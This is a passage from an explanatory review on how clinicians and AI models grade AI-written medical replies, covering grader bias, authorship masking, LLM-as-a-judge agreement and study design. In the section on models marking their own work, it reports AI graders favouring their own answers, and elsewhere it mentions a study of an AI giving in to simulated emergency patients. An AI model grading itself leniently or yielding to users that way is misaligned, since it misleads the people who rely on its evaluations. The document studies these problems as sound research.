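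Other panels come almost entirely from one kind of hospital. In *CDTD-Agent* (2026), a study of AI advice for a single diabetes case, 28 of the 30 expert graders worked at Grade III Level A hospitals, the top tier in China. They could judge whether the advice would suit a hospital like theirs, but a township clinic might lack the tests or specialists needed to follow it. These studies provide little evidence on whether place of practice changes the grade, though there is much stronger evidence that it changes the right answer.

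### Bias or a legitimate local standard?

Suppose a study finds that rural doctors often fail AI replies that city doctors pass. The rural doctors may be right, so adjusting their grades upwards, as one would for a strict examiner, could be a mistake. If the nearest scanner is four hours away, the man with back pain and weak legs needs an urgent transfer to a hospital that can both scan and treat him, and perhaps steroids before he leaves, rather than a day spent trying to arrange an MRI near home. "You need an MRI scan of your spine today" is incomplete advice for him, whether a rural or a city doctor grades it.

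The same rural doctor would be wrong to fail the reply for that reason if the man lived next door to the hospital. A local standard is legitimate when it follows the patient's circumstances, and it becomes a bias when graders apply their own circumstances to someone else's patient. Investigators can separate the two by writing a city version and a rural version of each case and asking both groups of doctors to grade the same reply to each. The pass rates might look like this:

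| Where the patient lives | Legitimate standard: city doctors | Legitimate standard: rural doctors | Bias: city doctors | Bias: rural doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Rural area | 50% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

City and rural doctors will both grade more strictly when the patient lives far from a scanner if their standard is legitimate, but if they are biased, each group will apply the standard of its own workplace to both patients. If the case doesn't mention where the patient lives, each doctor will imagine a local patient, so both explanations predict that 90% of city doctors and 50% of rural doctors will pass the reply.

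A third pattern is possible if the city doctors don't know what a rural clinic lacks. The two groups would agree about the city patient but disagree about the rural one, and the rural doctors' grades would deserve more weight.

Local custom alone does not justify a standard. Suppose rural doctors failed the reply because patients in their area usually wait until Monday for a scan. Pressure on the spinal cord does the same damage in rural areas as in cities, so the man needs treatment just as soon, even if a shortage of scanners changes how he should get it.

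Roles can be handled in the same way, by stating who will send the reply. If a nurse will send it, physicians and nurses should both fail a draft that promises a scan before a physician has agreed to order one. If a physician who can order the scan will send it, that objection no longer applies. Cao and colleagues asked their six clinicians who should answer each message, and the clinicians often disagreed. Some of the differences in their grades may therefore come from different assumptions about the sender.

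## What happens when graders can tell which text a machine wrote?

Graders make assumptions about who wrote a text as well as who will send it. Suppose a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. A doctor replies, "Best avoid it. Paracetamol is fine." An AI gives the same advice in four paragraphs, with a sympathetic opening and a list of reasons. A grader who isn't told which reply is which will probably guess.

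The AI's reply may deserve a higher mark because the reasons it gives are useful. But the grader could also be prejudiced in favour of AI, as another might be against it, or may like long, polished text whoever wrote it. The sympathetic opening may also make the medical content seem more accurate, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Hiding the author's name can prevent only the prejudice, and only if the grader can't tell from the text who wrote it.

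### Why removing the labels often fails

*AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students' Clinical Clerkship Logs* (Kondo, Donkers and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's written feedback on 161 weekly logs by medical students in Japan with written feedback from the students' supervising physicians. Ten faculty physicians and ten students scored the unlabeled feedback in random order, then said whether a human or an AI had written it. All 20 identified every source correctly.

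The AI's feedback averaged 382 characters and the supervisors' about 98, so length alone would often have revealed the source. Evaluators noted other clues in their comments. The AI tended to put criticism between compliments, and its Japanese read like a translation from English, while supervisors mentioned things they had seen on the ward that were not in the log. One evaluator called a piece of AI feedback "very ChatGPT-like" before being asked about its source. Asking graders to guess the source after scoring is still sensible because the question then can't prompt suspicion, but they may already be suspicious.

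The AI scored higher than the supervisors on all five qualities in the rubric. After Kondo and colleagues allowed for differences between evaluators, the differences remained significant for two qualities, addressing the criteria for a good log (4.43 against 2.73 out of 5) and giving clear directions for improvement (4.36 against 2.98). But the researchers had listed the five qualities in the AI's prompt and had not shown them to the supervisors, which gave the AI an advantage that even perfect masking would not have removed.

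In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, six senior clinicians rated 288 unlabelled answers to patients' questions, half written by an AI and half by one another. They identified the source correctly in 80.7% of ratings, and in 87.5% of those where they made a definite guess. When they guessed, five of the six were right at least 82% of the time, and the sixth was right 50% of the time.

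Graders who recognize the AI's text don't always give it higher marks. Krichevsky and colleagues report that their three physician graders could all reliably tell ChatGPT's answers from the hospital's despite the masking, and preferred the hospital's.

Masking authorship can work if investigators edit the text. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) took readers' letters from a Swedish newspaper's mental health column and had GPT-4 write alternative replies. They gave the model 20 earlier columns, told it to imitate a professional columnist and removed giveaways such as bullet points. The 43 mental health clinicians who rated the replies guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance.

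How often graders recognise AI-written text also depends on the model. In *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), eight urologists recognised 49.3% of AI-written research abstracts as AI-written, but only 40% of those by Claude. A team that changes models therefore has to check its masking again.

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read discussions of difficult diagnoses by an AI called CaBot and by physicians writing for a medical journal. They identified the author in only 26% of 62 trials, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. They could apparently tell the two kinds of text apart but attributed them to the wrong authors. One physician noted "Human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the human's. CaBot received higher marks, and any prejudice against AI among these physicians would have helped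 it, because they tended to mistake its text for a human's.

### Why a link between guesses and marks does not prove prejudice

The Swedish clinicians gave much higher marks to replies they believed an expert had written than to replies they attributed to AI. The averages were 4.12 and 2.42 out of 5 for emotional empathy, and 3.75 and 2.93 for scientific quality. Franke Föyen and colleagues conclude that clinicians are biased in favour of experts.

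But clinicians who assume that good writing comes from humans would produce the same pattern. Suppose half the replies are good and deserve a 4.5, half are poor and deserve a 2.5, and humans and AI wrote equal shares of each half. The graders mark every reply fairly, then guess "expert" for 80% of the good replies and 20% of the poor ones. The replies they attribute to experts average 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.1, and those they attribute to AI average 2.9. Their guesses are right only half the time, and the 1.2-point gap arises without any prejudice in the grading.

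In the diabetes study, by contrast, most of the six clinicians tended to give higher marks to answers they attributed to the AI. This doesn't prove prejudice either, because the AI's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.58, and the graders usually identified the source correctly. The researchers sensibly drew no causal conclusion, since they couldn't separate the effects of the believed source, the true source and the style of the answers.

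Splitting the scores by both guess and true source helps a little. *When ELIZA meets therapists* does this for replies by therapists and by ChatGPT:

| True author | Readers believed a therapist wrote it | Readers believed ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |

Each row compares replies from one source, so a difference in quality between ChatGPT and the therapists can't explain the gap between the columns. But readers may have credited ChatGPT's better replies to therapists. Investigators can reduce this problem by comparing graders who marked the same reply but guessed differently about who wrote it. Even then, a grader who happened to like the reply might give it a higher grade and guess that a human wrote it.

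If graders who can't tell the sources apart give the AI just as large a lead, recognizing its text probably didn't cause that lead. The diabetes panel had only one such clinician, too few for a useful comparison.

### Length and polish

Kondo and colleagues found that supervisors' longer feedback received higher marks on all five qualities, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.63, while the correlations for the AI's feedback were all close to zero. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* likewise reports that readers' satisfaction rose with the length of clinicians' replies to patients but not with the length of the AI's.

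Longer human-written feedback may have scored higher because very short replies leave things out. That is likelier than a simple preference for long text, which should have helped the AI too. One evaluator in Japan objected that "Thank you for your hard work" hardly counted as feedback. A few more sentences would have added content to that reply, while the AI's feedback usually covered the main points already. The AI's marks also clustered near the top of the scale, which left less variation for length to explain.

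The diabetes researchers tested whether length affected the grades, because the AI's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73. Word count had no significant relationship with overall quality. Among the clinicians' answers, longer ones scored lower for empathy, by about 0.24 points for every extra 100 words. But a statistical correction for length is unreliable when the two sources' lengths overlap so little. One clinician, whose answers averaged 191 words, offers a better comparison. The AI's answers to the same questions still tended to score higher, so length can't be the whole explanation for that difference, though this comparison rests on one person's 24 answers.

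Researchers can match length in advance, but shortening a text may also remove content. When Kondo and colleagues tried tight character limits in a pilot, the AI's feedback became superficial. A cleaner test would lengthen the doctor's reply about ibuprofen without adding information. If its marks rise, graders are rewarding length. The same approach can test for halo effects. Adding one sympathetic sentence should raise the mark for empathy but not the mark for accuracy.

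### Experiments that changed only the label

To isolate prejudice, researchers can show people identical text and choose at random who they say wrote it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, did this with 1,454 American adults. Each read a patient's question from Reddit and one answer, which either a physician or ChatGPT had written, under a label that might be false. Their average ratings for empathy, out of 5, were:

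| True author | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The physician label raised ratings by about 0.3 points, but ChatGPT's text raised them by about 1 point under either label. Trained coders who did not know that AI was involved judged the physicians' answers to be much more rushed and less structured than ChatGPT's. The physician label also raised ratings for quality, trust, liking and overall goodness. This could be a halo effect, but the label could also have influenced each rating separately.

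The way participants were excluded weakens this experiment. Ruben and colleagues removed more than 1,000 people for failing checks, including one that asked them to recall the stated author. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If the groups began equal in size, people who saw the chatbot label were far more likely to be excluded, and the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label they saw. Some people may not have believed the label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, some readers suspected that comments labelled as human were written by AI because they seemed too polished.

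Other experiments with lay readers mostly had similar results. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed identical advice to 2,280 people, who rated it less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a physician. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it supposedly came from a nurse, but whether the advice matched their intuition mattered more. A smaller experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), found that labels had little effect overall, although the "doctor" label increased trust in accurate AI answers but not in inaccurate ones.

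The evidence on clinicians is thinner and less consistent. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians diagnostic advice on eight chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but it was labeled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower on a 7-point scale when it was labeled as AI, about half the penalty they gave incorrect advice. Emergency and internal medicine physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

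Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the physicians with more expertise were averse to AI. But the difference between 0.53 and 0.22 could be chance, since it is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Two of the four questions behind the rating were about whether physicians trusted the source and would consult it again, so the score partly measured opinions of AI in general. The label had no significant effect on the physicians' final diagnoses.

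A similar experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found the opposite. Physicians gave higher ratings to advice labelled as AI. All the advice was correct, and some of it came with marks on the image, which may have made the AI seem more impressive. Both experiments tested short diagnostic advice, so they may not show how clinicians would grade a long reply to a patient.

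Lay readers usually rate text slightly lower when they think AI wrote it. Clinicians did the same in one experiment but rated such text higher in another. None of these experiments gave both groups the same text, so it is too early to say that the groups react differently.

### What a label could do to a large lead

In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026), ten primary care physicians in Spain each read two discharge reports for 12 patients, one by the hospital physician and one by an AI system. Each report was clearly labelled with its source. The AI's reports averaged 8.14 out of 10 and the hospital physicians' averaged 7.30.

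The researchers describe this as a large effect, with a rank-biserial correlation (r) of about 0.76. The calculation ranks the pairs of reports by the size of the difference in marks, then subtracts the share of the rank total that favours the physician (12%) from the share that favours the AI (88%). r measures how consistently one side wins, so it can be high even when the gaps in marks are small. The published figure matches a calculation with no ties among the 120 pairs, but some ties are likely when both sets of marks have a median of 8. If 30 pairs had tied and the calculation left them out, r would be about 0.58.

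Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues acknowledge that they could have masked the reports. They warn that graders may favour a text because they know AI produced it, an effect they call automation bias and describe as well documented. They consider a familiarity bias towards physicians' reports plausible but more speculative. Most of the label experiments found that an AI label lowered ratings, which suggests giving this second bias more weight.

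Bias for or against AI could be large enough to affect the comparison. The AI's lead of 0.84 points is about 9% of the scale's range, and the label shifted the radiologists' ratings of X-ray advice by about 9% of their scale's range. A bias of that size in favour of AI could account for the entire lead. If the bias went against AI instead, the lead without labels would be about twice as large. The diabetes AI's lead was about 20% of the range, so a bias of this size in favour of AI would explain less than half of it.

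The ten physicians did not always favour the AI. They scored its reports lower than the hospital physicians' reports on allergies (2.46 against 2.69 out of 3), because its stock phrases did not show whether anyone had checked. Three of the ten preferred the hospital physicians' reports overall.

Removing the labels might not have hidden the source, because the hospital physicians' reports contained typing errors, unexplained acronyms and a mixture of Catalan and Spanish. An editor could have corrected these before the grading, but they are real faults in a discharge report, so correcting them would probably have raised the physicians' marks.

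## Do automated graders remove these biases or inherit them?

The prompt for an automated grader usually contains the patient's question, the reply, the rubric and sometimes a few examples scored by physicians. The model returns a mark for each criterion in a format that software can add up, often with a short justification.

Automated grading is cheap and repeatable. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models grade answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. When a model graded the full set twice, its two sets of grades agreed with an average kappa of 0.90, while the average between pairs of clinicians was 0.32. Grading an answer cost about 12 cents with the most expensive model and $9.17 with a clinician.

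Two teams that use the same model and prompt will therefore apply nearly the same standard to the same replies, whereas two panels of three physicians probably would not. But that standard can still be too strict or too lenient, and consistent grading doesn't fix a faulty rubric. The model would give the gout reply full marks on its five criteria every time.

To check an automated grader, researchers ask physicians to mark a sample of the same replies and compare the verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported how often graders agreed with experts, with rates from 66% to 96%. The result depends partly on how researchers combine the experts' views. In one of these studies, the grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

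### What HealthBench's 0.709 means

OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts on the 34 consensus criteria. That score is better than it looks, given what a physician would score on the same measure.

The variance and disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas report for the same data allow a rough estimate. In 100 cases, two physicians would both give the commoner verdict in about 65, both give the rarer one in about 13, and split on 22. The F1 for each verdict is twice the number of shared verdicts, divided by that same figure plus the number of splits:

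- commoner verdict: 130 ÷ (130 + 22) = 0.86
- rarer verdict: 26 ÷ (26 + 22) = 0.54

The average is 0.70, so GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

No grader could score 1, because it can't agree with both physicians when they disagree with each other. A grader that matched the physicians whenever they agreed, and split its verdicts evenly on the rest, would score about 0.85. GPT-4.1 scored far enough below this that it must sometimes have contradicted two physicians who agreed.

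Some of those contradictions may have been correct. If both physicians missed a drug interaction and GPT-4.1 caught it, the model's macro-F1 would fall. A grader that had learned to miss the same interaction would score higher. Matching an average physician therefore shows that a grader can substitute for one, though it may miss the same things or different ones. It doesn't show how often either is right.

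### Eight graders on five tasks

An automated grader that agrees with physicians on one task may not agree with them on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models as graders on five tasks from earlier studies. Eleven physicians had scored the responses, which came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models.

Two of the tasks used the same 0-to-5 scale for how close a list of possible diagnoses comes to the correct diagnosis. One of these tasks used difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the other used real emergency patients. The remaining tasks used a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning, case-specific rubrics for management decisions, and a 10-point rubric for consultation notes. The table shows the share of responses on which each grader's score was within 1 point of the physicians'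 score on the 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% of the range on the other rubrics. The physicians' row shows how often their scores were that close to each other.

| Grader | Journal cases | Diagnostic reasoning | Management | Consultation notes | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 92% | 67% | 95% | 77% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 28% | 84% | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 68% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
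| GPT-5 | 87% | 30% | 71% | 75% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 49% | 74% | 65% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 46% | 72% | 76% | 87% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87% | 55% | 17% | 69% | 89% |
| Mistral-3-8B | 53% | 54% | 62% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 43% | 44% | 46% | 75% |
| PrecepTron (Qwen3-32B after further training) | 92% | 61% | 80% | 81% | 91% |

None of the eight original models matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude was the best of the eight on management, notes and emergency cases, and the worst on diagnostic reasoning.

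The three commercial models gave different average scores to the same responses using the same rubric. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini gave 74% of the available points, the same as the physicians, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. On the journal cases, GPT-5 gave 80%, Gemini 77% and Claude 71%, all below the physicians' 88%.

No single model was consistently strict or lenient either. Claude scored the journal cases 17 points lower than the physicians did, but the emergency cases 4 points higher (82% against 78%), although both tasks used the same scale. Claude therefore rated the emergency answers 11 points above the journal answers, whereas the physicians rated them 10 points below. The two tasks came from different studies, so the physicians' own standard may also have shifted between them. Either way, using the same automated grader doesn't make scores from two kinds of case comparable,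 which is also a problem for LiveMedBench's comparisons between specialties.

Some of the matches with physicians are weaker than they look. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini's 68% was close to the physicians' 67%, but its weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones, was 0.80 against the physicians' 0.92. The comparison also favoured the models. Buckley and colleagues compared the physicians with one another, but compared each model with the physicians' reconciled or average score where one existed, and an average is easier to match than one person's mark.

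MedQADE, the German flashcard benchmark by Philipp and colleagues, shows how much the choice of human baseline can matter. The average kappa was 0.61 between pairs of physicians, but 0.71 between a single physician and the consensus of the other nine. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine automated graders, agreed with the physicians' consensus at 0.69. It looks clearly better than a physician against the 0.61 baseline, but slightly worse against the 0.71 baseline, which is the fair comparison. The weakest grader, the small Gemma 3 4B, reached only 0.33.

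### Training a grader on one panel's marks

Buckley and colleagues address this by training a model on a few of the physicians' scores. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which is small enough to run inside a hospital, with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data came from only 2 to 46 cases per task. Most physician scores were high, so the team repeated the rarer low and middling ones to keep the model from learning to score everything highly.

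The result, PrecepTron, agreed with physicians 4 to 15 percentage points more often than Qwen3-32B had on every task. For diagnostic reasoning, 93 scored responses to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting examples in the prompt was less reliable. Five scored examples lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and an automatically optimised prompt lowered agreement on management from 72% to 63%.

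PrecepTron matched or beat the physicians' agreement on three tasks by the measure in the table, but by weighted kappa it did so only on the journal cases. On the emergency cases, kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 with training even though raw agreement rose. The tests for diagnostic reasoning and management used only four and three new cases, respectively, so those percentages could change considerably with different cases.

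The team then used PrecepTron to rescore the responses in five published studies, and it reproduced their main findings. This helps compare a new model with old results, because the standard stays the same, but it isn't an independent check on those results. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits its panel's preferences and biases, and one of their examples may show this. GPT-5 was given only the opening words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, and it suggested an overactive thyroid and two common rhythm disorders. The real diagnosis was an abnormal passage between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron gave GPT-5's list 5 out of 5. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment that may reflect the leniency of the physician whose marks PrecepTron learned from, though the score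 looks more like a plain error.

Their experiments with shortened cases also point to a fault in a rubric. Given about two dozen words on a 63-year-old woman with worsening fatigue, GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression. She actually had pernicious anaemia, but PrecepTron still gave the reply at least 80% of the points because the rubric rewards well-organised reasoning. No physician checked that score, so it may be too high. But if PrecepTron applied the rubric correctly, a careful physician would have had to give the same mark.

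Buckley and colleagues suggest training separate graders on marks from generalists and specialists, or from local physicians. This would show how much a study's conclusions depend on its panel, but they haven't tried it yet.

### Graders that fit some criteria and not others

A grader can agree well with clinicians overall and still be useless on some criteria. In the Rwandan study, six local general practitioners and five automated graders scored the same 11 criteria from 1 to 5. Williams and colleagues counted a grader as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on eight.

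All five models largely missed the demographic bias that the clinicians found, giving nearly every answer a perfect mark on that criterion. Length also affected the models' marks, even though the prompt told them to ignore it. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher mark by 1.2 for the clinicians and GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Claude matched the clinicians most closely but was also one of the graders most influenced by length.

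When the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, the average gap between MedGemma's scores and the clinicians' scores grew by 0.24 points and GPT-5's gap grew by 0.12 points, while GPT-OSS's gap shrank.

These results are far worse than HealthBench's. HealthBench reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. Williams and colleagues attribute the difference partly to HealthBench's specific yes-or-no criteria. That seems right, although these 34 are the criteria shared across conversations. The Rwandan clinicians could also draw on local knowledge missing from the prompt, and the two studies defined a match differently.

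Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite the Rwandan results as a reason to check an automated grader separately on each criterion. They used GPT-OSS-120B to grade AI second opinions on difficult cases, and tuned its instructions against six physicians' marks from 0 to 3. On new cases, tuning reduced the average error from 1.22 to 0.63 points for factual grounding and from 0.89 to 0.50 for management, but the error for safety stayed at about 1 point.

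The grader's scores for the quality of the final conclusion were off by 1.67 points on average. A grader that ignored the text and always gave 1.5 would never be off by more than 1.5. The 1.67 figure may include penalties for missing scores, but it is still too large for the grader to be of much use on this criterion. Bokov and colleagues nevertheless rely on these scores to identify forming a conclusion as the models' main weakness. The models may well be weak at this, but scores this inaccurate can't establish it.

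Agreement can vary just as much on narrower tasks. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which evaluates replies to users with signs of psychosis, reports an overall kappa of 0.74 between AI and human graders, but kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three models voted on whether an AI had given in to a simulated emergency patient. Their majority verdict matched two physicians almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. However, the models never used a third label, "avoidance", which one physician gave to 5 of the 95 conversations and the other to 10.

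### Why a panel of models may not help

Combining several models should cancel out their individual biases. In the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, panels of models had some of the highest agreement rates, including 90% for one panel of three. This supports using panels, but they worked on different tasks from the single graders, and those tasks may have been easier.

Panels of models did little or no better than single models when researchers compared them on the same material. The best panel in Rwanda matched the clinicians on five criteria instead of four, but Williams and colleagues had chosen its weights using the same data. In MedQADE, the best panel of five had a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. The psychosis panel scored 0.74, slightly below its best member's 0.75. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) also found no benefit from more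 graders on 50 replies, where all four models were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

One reason may be that the models, like physicians from one department, share biases that averaging can't remove. In the Rwandan data, pairs of models agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.53, but a model and a clinician agreed at only 0.22.

### Marking their own work

A model may also favour its own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and specialists compared the same pairs of answers. The models generally picked the same best system as the specialists but ranked the rest differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the specialists' (Kendall's tau of -0.2).

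Philipp and colleagues compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with verdicts on the same answers by models from other families. Four of the five models passed their own answers more often than the other families' models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the fifth passed its own 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, a model also passed answers from another model in its own family, such as the GPT series, more often than models from other families did.

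This comparison holds the answers constant, but it doesn't separate self-preference from general leniency. A model that passed 10 points more of everyone's answers would also pass 10 points more of its own. Buckley and colleagues had three models grade their own and one another's responses, and found no systematic self-preference on four tasks. The size of the bias probably depends on the model and the task, so a study that uses a model to grade itself needs its own check for self-preference.

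Most of the automated graders in MedQADE hardly ever used the option to abstain, even on hard questions. The typical physician abstained on 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models closest to the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each. The two models that abstained most often, at 6% and 4%, were the weakest graders, and they abstained almost as often on easy questions as on hard ones. Investigators know to find someone better qualified when a physician abstains, but if an automated grader always gives a verdict, they have no such signal to help them tell its mistakes on unfamiliar material from its sound judgments.

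### When one company supplies the benchmark, the grader and a tested model

Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that general-purpose models outperformed two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected strongly to the first version because it used OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the only grader, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the top performers. The reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" and argued that even if GPT-5 had never seen the test questions, OpenAI might have trained it towards the same style and priorities that the benchmark and grader rewarded.

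The researchers agreed that the risk was real, so they replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They also collected 100 questions that clinicians had asked during routine work at NYU Langone, and had 12 physicians score the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Physicians' average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
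| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The reviewer replied that "residual circularity remains", because the three models on the voting panel were also the general-purpose models being tested. Each had one of the three votes on its own answers, while the clinical tools had none. The authors accepted this criticism too, and the final version describes the physicians' scores as the primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

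All 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, which is a good answer to the objection about the grader, although they agreed poorly on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20). GPT-5.2 came first on HealthBench and second with the physicians. That would fit a slight bias in HealthBench towards OpenAI's models, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini was small enough to be due to chance.

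The new questions are not entirely independent of OpenAI either. Clinicians had originally entered them into the hospital's own GPT system, so the sample may over-represent questions that clinicians thought a general-purpose model could answer. Questions they had typed into UpToDate might have produced a smaller gap.

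## How should a study be designed so that its scores hold beyond its own panel and disease?

Suppose a hospital wants to choose between two AI systems that draft replies to patients. It can test them only in cardiology and dermatology, but it hopes to use the better one everywhere. The investigators have to separate the quality of the replies from how well the rubric fits each specialty and how the graders tend to mark. They have to plan for this before grading begins, because statistical analysis cannot replace comparisons that were left out of the study.

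### State which cases and graders the scores should represent

The investigators start by defining two populations. The first is the cases, which might be all the messages patients send to outpatient clinics in a year. A random sample of these messages would show how the systems usually perform but might contain few emergencies. A set of deliberately chosen dangerous cases would test how the systems handle emergencies, but the average score would be a poor estimate of their performance in an ordinary week. The investigators could use both sets and report the results separately.

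The second population is the graders, such as all the clinicians who might have to approve a draft. Radiologists likewise have to choose both images and readers when they compare two kinds of scan. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* recommends using images from the patients of interest and readers typical of those who would read the scans in practice. Of the 51 radiology studies reviewed in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, 34 selected cases by extra criteria, such as difficulty, but only 18 of those explained how. Eleven of the 51 did not describe their readers' experience.

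### Split the rubric, then pilot it in another specialty

The rubric needs a shared core of criteria that mean the same thing in every specialty, and a list of medical content for each disease or case. For example, "Tells the patient how soon to seek care" can be a core criterion if the list gives the deadline, such as the same day for suspected arteritis or no deadline for stable eczema. Graders can then apply the same criterion without having to know every disease.

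Kapoor, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, similarly used the same seven criteria for 20 patients' questions about dental X-rays, and wrote a separate guide for each question, listing the essential content, acceptable qualifications and unsafe statements. They also told graders how to divide faults between criteria. For example, an omission counted against completeness, and counted as misinformation only if it left a misleading impression.

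The hospital should report core scores separately from scores on the disease-specific lists. Core scores offer some basis for comparing cardiology with dermatology, but disease-specific scores are comparable only between systems that answered the same cases.

Next, the investigators pilot the rubric in a specialty that was not used to develop it, such as urology, with graders who did not help write it. Urologists write the case lists, but the core stays unchanged. About 30 replies, some with deliberate errors, should be enough to expose the worst problems. The investigators look for criteria that graders mark "not applicable", criteria that nearly every reply passes, and serious faults that graders mention in comments but cannot record in a score.

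In the dental study, the triage criterion applied to only one of the 20 questions. All three graders gave every ChatGPT answer the top mark for accuracy and safety, so those criteria could not distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. A pilot could have revealed both problems in time to add harder questions.

### Recruit a panel that separates role, experience and setting

A mixed panel should include graders with every combination of the characteristics being compared. If all the senior graders are physicians at a teaching hospital and all the juniors are nurses at rural clinics, a gap in scores between the two groups could come from experience, role or setting. Two roles, two levels of experience and two settings make eight combinations. With three graders in each, or 24 in all, a comparison by role, experience or setting has 12 people on each side.

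Whether 12 graders per group is enough depends on how much individual graders vary. Suppose the true gap in severity between seniors and juniors is 0.4 points on a 5-point scale. If the standard deviation of severity within each group is 0.3 points, a study of this size will detect the gap nearly nine times in ten. If it is 0.7, as it was for the emergency physicians who rated one-sentence patient summaries, the study will detect the gap only about one time in four.

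Comparing the two AI systems takes far fewer graders than comparing residents with consultants, because each grader can mark both systems but belongs to only one seniority group. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* treats these comparisons as separate designs for this reason. A hospital that only wants to choose a system can recruit a smaller mixed panel, as long as it doesn't draw conclusions about seniority.

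### Calibrate on common examples

Before the real grading, each grader independently marks the same practice replies, and then the panel discusses what each mark means. The investigators add each decision to the written rubric so that a later panel can use it.

They should finish this before grading starts. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, the diabetes study in which clinicians recognised most of the AI's answers, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) clarified how to apply two of the criteria while grading was under way. For instance, they told graders not to mark down a good explanation for lacking next steps if the question did not call for any. The advice was sensible, but graders may have applied different rules before and after receiving it.

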